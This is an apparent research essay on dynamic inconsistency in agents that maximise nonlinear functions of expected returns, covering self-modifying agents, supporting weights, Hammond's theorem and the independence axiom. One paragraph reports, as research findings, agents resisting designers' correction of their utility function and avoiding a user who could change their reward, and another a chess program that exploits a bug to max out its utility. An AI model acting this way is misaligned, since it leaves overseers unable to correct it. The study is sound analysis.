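An agent that can rewrite its own program could use this ability to bind itself or to remove a commitment. Everitt and colleagues model agents that can change their policy or utility function at every step, and compare three ways such an agent might evaluate its actions.

- A hedonistic agent judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time. Its best move is to adopt a function that always gives the highest score. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it do this, and no longer needs to play well.
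- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if it had not modified itself. It is indifferent between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified version would actually do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original function, in any situation the agent actually reaches.

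Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only if this strictly increases their expected utility. Everitt and colleagues show that the result for realistic agents does not need this condition.

The ignorant agent resembles a replanning agent, and the realistic agent resembles an anticipating one. However, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent maximises an expected discounted sum, so their theorem does not directly cover f(J). Their proof relies on the Bellman recursion. If a new policy would do worse by the original function after some event, adopting it would also lower the agent's expected utility now, so the agent keeps its current policy.

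An agent with an outer objective can end up with a worse plan by keeping the same function. The anticipating ship has a faster plan if it rewrites its program to use a threshold of 0.978 at B after a direct flight, instead of 0.88 in every state. The foresight that leads a realistic agent to preserve its utility function would therefore lead this ship to change the objective it uses at B.

Once the ship carries a target, it has no reason to change back. At B it would use its current debt of 0.978 to judge whether to return to the 0.88 threshold. It would keep the debt because it would foresee that the lower threshold leads to a direct flight home, which succeeds with probability only 0.9.

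An agent that preserves its objective can cause problems if the objective is wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, or to stop learning what its designers value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that take their own later inconsistency into account. Under its assumptions, these agents can have no reason to interfere with their reward function except to preserve it. In one example, such an agent collects rocks and avoids the user, who could change its reward function. An agent that protects a carried target from its own later choices might protect it from its user in the same way.

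## Whether such agents are pushed toward linear objectives

An agent that ranks plans by a fixed weighted sum of its expected returns avoids these problems, because the Bellman recursion finds its best plan and that plan stays best at every later state. Several theorems suggest that an agent with a nonlinear objective ends up with a linear one, though most of them prove something weaker. They rest on quite different assumptions.

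### Supporting weights

Suppose f increases in every return and the agent may randomise. Its attainable set is then convex, since tossing a coin between two plans gives expected returns on the straight line between theirs. No plan can beat the best plan on every return, because f would rank that plan higher. A straight line (or a plane, with more returns) therefore touches the attainable set at the best plan, with the whole set on one side. The tilt of this line gives a set of non-negative weights, called the plan's supporting weights, under which the best plan also has the highest weighted sum of expected returns.

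In Space Traders, the best randomised plan teleports out with probability 0.8, otherwise goes out by the indirect route, and always comes home by the indirect route. Let a successful voyage be worth w units of time, so that a plan scores w × success − time. A mixture of two plans can have the highest score only if both plans score the same:

w − 22 = 0.85w − 8.5,

which gives w = 90. With this weight, the Bellman recursion gives the following values.

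| Planet | Indirect | Direct | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 − 10 = 80 | 0.9 × 90 − 7.9 = 73.1 | 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 |
| A | −12 + 80 = 68 | −5.5 + 0.9 × 80 = 66.5 | 0.85 × 80 = 68 |

A ship with this linear objective has no reason to change its mind at B, where the indirect route is strictly best, or to toss its coin again at A, where both results are worth 68. Because the results are equal, it also has no need to toss the coin at all. Always teleporting out scores 68, although it succeeds with probability 0.85 and misses the target. Always going indirect also scores 68, although it takes 22 units of time instead of 11.2. The 80:20 mix comes from the threshold, which the linear objective doesn't include. Adjusting the weight doesn't restore the mix, since the ship always teleports out at 89 and never does at 91.

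The weights are also specific to one environment. Suppose the ship learns before it leaves that the direct route home now succeeds with probability 0.98 and takes 7.98 units on average. With w still at 90, its best plan is "indirect, direct", which succeeds with probability 0.98 and takes almost 20 units. A ship that kept the threshold of 0.88 could mix "teleport, direct" with "indirect, direct" and take about 11 units. The supporting weight for that mix is about 89.8, so a weight 0.2 higher makes the linear ship choose a plan that takes nearly twice as long.

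If the ship is not allowed to randomise, its best plan need not maximise any linear objective. The best deterministic plan, "direct, indirect", beats "indirect, indirect" only if the weight w is at most 75, and beats "teleport, indirect" only if w is at least 120, so no linear objective selects it.

When f is smooth, the supporting weights are its slopes at the best plan. If some other plan had a higher weighted sum, mixing a little of it into the best plan would raise f. For the agent that maximises J₁ × J₂ for two users, the best plan has expected returns of (5, 5), where both slopes are 5, so the users count equally. In the branch where the agent chooses between (0, 10) and (4, 4), the sums are 10 and 8, so an agent that maximised J₁ + J₂ would strictly prefer (0, 10) and carry out the original plan without any commitment.

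This gives an agent that foresees its own inconsistency a reason to adopt the weights, as one more way to bind itself. The reason is limited because the agent has to solve the nonlinear problem to find the weights, and solve it again if the environment changes. The weights also don't capture the purpose of f. An agent that maximises J₁ + J₂ is indifferent between giving everything to one user and sharing it if the sum is the same. As Skalse and Abate's results imply, the weighted sum can have the same best plan as a nonlinear objective but rank the other plans differently.

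### Using the slopes as a reward

Learning algorithms can use the slopes of f before finding the best plan. They compute the slopes at the current policy's expected returns, use them as weights in an ordinary reward, improve the policy for that reward, and repeat.

Suppose the two-user agent starts with the plan to choose (4, 4), which has expected returns of (7, 2). The slopes there are 2 for the first user and 7 for the second. With these slopes as weights, (4, 4) is worth 36 and (0, 10) is worth 70, so the agent switches. At the new expected returns of (5, 5), it still prefers (0, 10), so the process stops.

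This procedure can also cycle. In the earlier example where each action benefits one of two users, the policy "always A" has expected returns of (10, 0), and the slopes are 0 and 10. Only the second user's return has any weight, so the best response is "always B", which reverses the slopes and makes "always A" the best response again. An algorithm can escape this cycle by keeping a running mixture of all the policies it has found and computing the slopes for the mixture. Each round then favours the user with the lower expected return, and the mixture's expected returns approach (5, 5).

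At that point both users have the same weight and every policy scores the same. An agent that kept the final reward but discarded the mixture could end up serving only one user. So the resulting agent does not have a linear objective, even though each step of the algorithm solves a linear problem.

### The linear problem an anticipating agent solves

Supporting weights reproduce the precommitted agent's plan. The anticipating agent's behaviour also solves a linear problem, but a different one. Björk and colleagues prove that whenever a problem in their framework has an equilibrium, there is an ordinary expected-reward problem whose optimal policy is the equilibrium policy and whose optimal value is the equilibrium score. They construct it by computing the correction terms from the extended Bellman system under the equilibrium policy and adding them to the reward at each step.

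In the earlier example with two bets in a row, the correction for a stake of u is −0.025u². The associated linear problem is therefore to maximise

E[X − 0.025u₁² − 0.025u₂²],

where X is the total gain and u₁ and u₂ are the stakes. Each bet contributes 0.5u − 0.025u² on average, which is highest at a stake of 10. The total is 5, exactly what the anticipating investor gets from its original objective.

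The two objectives score other plans differently. The precommitted investor's plan scores 5.625 on the original objective but only about 4.22 on the linear one. The linear objective penalises the size of each stake, so it does not reward making the two branches more alike.

Björk and colleagues regard the result as mostly theoretical, because one must know the equilibrium to write down the linear problem. In continuous time with a single source of noise, the penalty for taking risk depends on how strongly the expected final outcome responds to current wealth, which in turn depends on what the later players do.

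The linear problem is not unique either. The exponential utility mentioned earlier, −e^(−2cX), also reproduces an anticipating mean-variance investor's behaviour, but only if the investor trades continuously. In the two-bet example, with c = 0.025, it would lead to stakes of about 11 instead of 10.

According to Vigna, Björk and Murgoci concluded in 2010 that economists gain nothing by studying inconsistent preferences, since some consistent utility function always produces the same behaviour. Vigna concludes instead that an agent that plans this way has in effect changed its preferences. The two-bet example supports Vigna. An observer who saw only the stakes of 10 could not tell which objective the investor had, but if someone offered to carry out the precommitted plan for the investor, its choice would depend on its objective.

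### Plans that stay best

Vigna also has a theorem that seems to rule out nonlinear objectives whenever a plan stays best. It covers objectives of the form

(an ordinary expectation) + h(E[X]),

where X is final wealth and h is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. If some plan is best from every later time and level of wealth, the theorem concludes that h must be linear, apart from a constant. The precommitted, replanning and anticipating agents then all behave alike. There is also a technical condition, which holds automatically if h is strictly convex: news that arrives between any two times must be able to move the expected final wealth into a region where h curves.

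The proof assumes that values follow the Bellman recursion, so the plan's current value equals the average of its later values plus any reward in between. The average of the later values contains the average of h over the expectations the agent may come to have, while the current value contains h of the overall expectation. When h is strictly convex and new information changes the expectation, the average of h is strictly larger than h of the overall expectation. This contradicts the recursion, so h cannot curve.

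The weak point is the assumption that the values follow the recursion. Vigna infers this from the fact that the plan stays best, but a plan can stay best even when the values do not average in this way. Suppose an agent maximises only exp(E[X]). Its wealth fluctuates at random and falls at a rate of u², where u is the agent's action, so the best action is always 0. This plan maximises E[X], and therefore exp(E[X]), from every state, even though the exponential is strictly convex and so not linear.

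The theorem thus needs a further condition. The earlier result about ties suggests that the agent's options must be able to change J₁, the ordinary expectation, and J₂ = E[X] independently. Consistency in every environment then requires the sets of tied plans, J₁ + h(J₂) = constant, to be straight and parallel, which is true only if h is linear. This requirement doesn't apply to the exponential example because everything in it depends on one expected return.

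The mean-variance investor is still dynamically inconsistent. Vigna's formulas show that its best plan depends on when it starts and how much wealth it has then, so no plan can stay best for it.

### Hammond's theorem and its weaker relatives

The best-known argument for linearity comes from the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he considers how an agent behaves in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. He requires the agent's behaviour to be consistent in every part of a tree and to depend only on the consequences available, whatever the shape of the tree. He proves that the agent must then satisfy the independence axiom and, if its behaviour is also continuous, must maximise expected utility.

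*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) restates the theorem with two separate conditions. An agent is consistent if its strategies in all decision trees maximise one fixed ranking of the final lotteries. It satisfies separability if it makes the same choice at a last decision in every tree that contains that decision.

The core of the proof needs only two trees. In one, the agent chooses between lotteries P and Q. In the other, it faces the same choice with probability a, and otherwise gets lottery R. If it chooses P in the first tree, separability implies that it also chooses P in the second. Consistency then requires it to rank "P with probability a, otherwise R" at least as high as "Q with probability a, otherwise R". Since this holds for any R and a, it is the independence axiom.

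If we replace lotteries with expected returns, the theorem implies that f must rank plans in the same order as some weighted sum of those returns. It doesn't determine which condition an agent with a nonlinear f should give up. A precommitted agent gives up separability, while a replanning or anticipating agent keeps separability but gives up consistency, because its behaviour as a whole doesn't maximise any single ranking, or at least not its original one.

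Gul and Lantto accept that separability may be too strong and propose milder conditions, one of which concerns equally good strategies. Suppose you think that driving to work if it rains and cycling if it is sunny is as good a plan as taking the bus if it rains and walking if it is sunny. Then the plan of driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should be just as good. If it isn't, you can't decide what to do in the rain without knowing what you would do in the sun.

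The two-user agent fails this test. Suppose that in each of two equally likely branches it can give a return of 10 to either user. Two plans serve a different user in each branch, and both score 25. But following one plan in the first branch and the other in the second can give everything to the first user, which scores 0.

Another of their conditions applies to a later decision whose options were all available at the start. Any of those options that was among the best at the start must still be among the best. They argue that the agent can hardly be disappointed if it can still have what it wanted most. They prove that, for continuous rankings in which more money is better, each of these conditions is equivalent to betweenness, which means that if two lotteries tie, every mixture of them ties with both. Each set of tied lotteries must then be flat, but different sets need not be parallel.

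A firm that maximises expected earnings divided by expected hours has an objective of this kind. Suppose there are two equally likely branches. In one, the firm earns 1 in 5 hours. In the other, it can take a short job that earns 4 in 1 hour or a long one that earns 9 in 3 hours. At the start, the long job gives expected earnings per expected hour of 5 / 4 = 1.25 and the short one gives 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, so the firm plans to take the long job. Once it reaches that branch, the short job earns 4 per hour and the long one only 3, so it switches to the short job. Although betweenness does not make the firm consistent under re-evaluation, it does make planning easier, because any plan with the best ratio also maximises expected earnings minus 1.25 times expected hours, which the firm can do one branch at a time.

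Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, asks when an outsider who knows an agent's preferences can exploit it. The outsider can let some of the uncertainty resolve, then offer to replace what remains with something the agent likes better. The agent is exploited if a series of such swaps leaves it with a distribution of wealth that is plainly worse than the one it began with.

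Whether an outsider can exploit the agent depends on what the agent starts with. If it starts with a gamble whose result the outsider can observe, any violation of independence makes some starting gamble exploitable, meaning that the outsider never loses money and sometimes gains. If it starts with a certain amount of wealth, it is safe as long as its preferences are quasi-convex, which means that it never prefers a mixture of two gambles to both of them. Green concludes that the case for quasi-convexity is strong but the case for independence is qualified, because the exploitable gambles may never arise. This qualification is weaker for an agent in a random environment, which starts with a gamble almost by definition.

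Dekel and colleagues compare these results with Machina's view that consistency places no restriction on preferences, because past risks still affect an agent's choices. The last column of the table below restates the conditions for vectors of expected returns instead of lotteries.

| Result | Main assumption | Restriction on preferences | An f that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina | the agent evaluates the whole plan | none | J₁ × J₂ |
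| Green | no exploitation from certain wealth | quasi-convexity | the larger of J₁ and J₂ |
| Gul and Lantto | parts of tied strategies can be combined | betweenness | earnings per hour |
| Hammond | consistency and separability | independence | J₁ + J₂ |

Most objectives that designers choose for fairness, balance or exploration pass only the loosest of these tests, because they are meant to reward mixtures, which quasi-convexity rules out. Gul and Lantto suggest that such cases, like Machina's example of a mother with one treat for two children, concern equity more than rational choice under uncertainty. That is a fair point about the study of rational choice, but a designer who wants an agent to treat users equally can't ignore equity.

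Hammond's conditions may also not be requirements of rationality. Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that Hammond's argument shifts between treating only outcomes as an agent's ends and treating gambles as ends too. She thinks the threat of a sure loss makes a better case for separability than Hammond's two conditions, but she rejects that case too.

### An agent that wants its expectation inside a band

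Supporting weights exist for any f that increases in every return. Armstrong's examples in *Agents that don't become maximisers* do not meet this condition, because his agents maximise f(E[U]), where U is a utility and f rises and then falls. One of them wants the expected utility to lie strictly between 4 and 6 and is indifferent among values in that range.

The agent has three actions, which yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One of them, picked uniformly at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. It therefore has eight deterministic policies.

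| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Expected utility | In the band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | no |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | no |

The only two policies in the table that succeed are circular. The one in the top row picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which no fixed ranking of the three actions could produce. Choosing at random also works, since its expected utility is 5. But random choice is optimal for an expected utility maximiser only if it is indifferent between all its policies, which this agent is not.

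The attainable expected utilities run from 1.67 to 8.33, and no linear objective singles out the agent's target of 5. A positive weight on U makes the top of the range optimal, a negative weight makes the bottom optimal, and a weight of zero makes every value optimal. The same holds with several returns. From any point in the interior of the attainable set, the agent can increase the weighted sum by moving a little in the direction of the weights, unless they are all zero. A smooth f that peaks in the interior has zero slope there in every direction, so its gradient gives only zero weights.

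Whether the agent wants to modify itself depends on the utilities available. If they are 0, 5 and 10, it can wait, take 5 whenever that is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. Each choice then falls in the band, and so does the overall expectation. If the utilities are 0, 4 and 11, the circular policies still average 5, but an agent left with 0 and 4 can't get into the band by any choice. Both options score 0, so it might pick the option with utility 0, and the overall expectation would then stay below 4 even if the agent stayed within the band in the other two cases. The agent therefore has a reason to bind itself in advance. In a reply to a comment, Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it usually to turn into something else. However, this instability does not push the agent toward maximising U.

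The claim that such agents are pushed toward linear objectives is meaningful only if the linear objective uses the original returns. Otherwise, the agent's successor would count as an expected utility maximiser whatever its policy, because, as Everitt and colleagues showed, one can invent a utility function for any policy that rewards each choice it makes.

An agent whose only target is a minimum level of E[U] can become a maximiser and still meet its target. Armstrong presents the band, which also sets an upper limit, as an attempt to prevent this, because extreme policies may have dangerous side effects. He also points out that the agent can stay within the band by mixing an extreme policy with deliberate failure. For example, a band of 0.8 to 1 allows a policy that yields a utility of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. One commenter suggests limiting the variance as well as the mean.

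### The dispute over independence

In a 2022 LessWrong comment, the researcher Scott Garrabrant went further and rejected expected utility maximisation itself. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes him as saying that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it observes that it is not in them. He came to believe this assumption is a mistake through research on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a complete policy in advance and still cares about possible worlds after learning that it is not in them.

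If the two-user agent still cares about the branch it did not enter, it will choose (0, 10), because the first user has already had a chance of getting 10. If it has stopped caring about that branch, it will choose (4, 4). Garrabrant's point removes a reason for independence without giving a reason to violate it. An updateless agent can maximise an ordinary expected return, and then it makes the same choices as one that updates.

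An economy may be an example of a stable system that violates the independence axiom. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* takes the idea from Garrabrant. Suppose two people have equal wealth, and one of them fears a flood and buys insurance from the other. If the flood never comes, the insurer is richer and has more say over what gets produced. So the economy's "preferences" in dry years depend on how likely a flood was. The post offers this tentatively because it has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from theft or invasion. Its author knows of no such account for expected utility maximisers either.

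The standard reply is that the outcomes have to include whatever the agent cares about, as Gustafsson says of the mother with one treat. Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, says the same of a parent who would rather toss a coin than choose which of two children gets an old car, and adds a test. Suppose the parent could instead ask the children's eccentric former kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely. A parent who cared only about equal probabilities would be just as happy with that. Most parents would not be, which suggests they care about something that actually happens, such as a fair procedure.

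This is a serious objection to using f(J) for a single run, because an expected return is not something that happens in that run. It has less force when J stands for an average over many runs. If a company sends out 10,000 ships, the share that come back is a fact about the world, and the company can value it nonlinearly. Its utility is then a function of the fleet's result, and maximising the expectation of that utility satisfies independence. The violation appears only when one treats each ship as a separate agent with the company's objective.

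*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the axiom becomes impossible to violate if the description of an outcome may include the agent's disappointment, the history of the decision or the method of randomising, because any pattern of choice then fits. If outcomes are only amounts of money, the axiom rules out some choices, including ones that many people make and defend. For an artificial agent, the designer's reward functions fix the description of outcomes, so the axiom restricts its choices, and maximising min(J₁, J₂) violates it.

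The post's main argument starts from Hammond's theorem, in which consistency and separability together imply independence. Consistency alone is enough to stop an exploiter from charging an agent to change its plan and then charging it again to change back. An agent can therefore drop separability and violate independence without being exploited in this way. The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers tried for centuries to prove before they found that geometry works without it.

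This is logically correct, and the precommitted agents in the earlier examples confirm it. The post originally made the same claim about anticipating agents, but its author withdrew it after the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that these agents sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent either acts against its present preferences or has changed them. The post's author replied that an agent does neither if its preference was always about the whole course of events.

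That reply works for an agent that evaluates the whole plan at every state, because its ranking never changes, but not for one that applies f only to the remaining return, because it has a new ranking at each state. The disagreement is therefore about which agent counts as keeping the same objective, and Hammond's theorem cannot settle this. One commenter thinks separability needs no further defence, because an agent that violates it passes over an option it would now prefer, but this assumes that the agent's preferences concern only the remaining options.

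The post's own model of an agent without independence is less convincing. It comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this is the same as maximising expected log wealth, which satisfies independence. The author replies that when gains and losses are additive, the agent should ignore risk under the theory, so its attitude to a gamble depends on the context. Another commenter answers that an agent that ignored the risk of large losses could be ruined, which would harm long-run growth. Critics also note that sticking to a plan made at the start proves little, since expected utility maximisers do so too.

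### Many small decisions

Repetition is a more practical pressure toward linear behaviour. *On The Independence Axiom* cites a 2009 post by Armstrong about an agent that faces many independent gambles of limited variance. As the results add up, the variation in the total shrinks relative to its mean, so even an agent that rejects the independence axiom comes to choose almost as an expected utility maximiser would. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that wealth often multiplies instead of adding up, in which case the typical growth rate matters more than the mean.

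Something similar happens with outer objectives. If an agent applies f to the total of many small tasks, no single task changes the total much, so the slopes of f stay nearly constant and act as fixed weights. Suppose the agent that maximises J₁ × J₂ faces its two-branch problem in 100 independent rounds, with no discounting, and re-evaluates its plan each round, counting only returns still to come. In the last round, it still prefers (4, 4) to (0, 10). In every earlier round, it makes the choice it planned at the start. With one round to come, it can take (0, 10) now and plan to take (4, 4) next time, for expected totals of (7, 12) and a score of 84. Taking (4, 4) now leads to at most (9, 9), which scores 81. Over the 100 rounds, re-evaluation lowers the score measured from the start from 250,000 to 249,494, about 0.2%. When the agent faced the problem only once, the same mistake lowered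 its score by 44%.

Averaging over many voyages makes the ship's threshold less of a problem in the same way. Suppose a ship at B has to succeed with probability 0.88 on average over its current voyage and all later ones. Taking the indirect route home takes 10 units of time longer than teleporting, but it raises the probability of success by 0.15, which lets the ship take more risks later and save 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 units. If at least four more voyages lie ahead, the ship can use all of that extra 0.15, so it flies home by the indirect route as planned.
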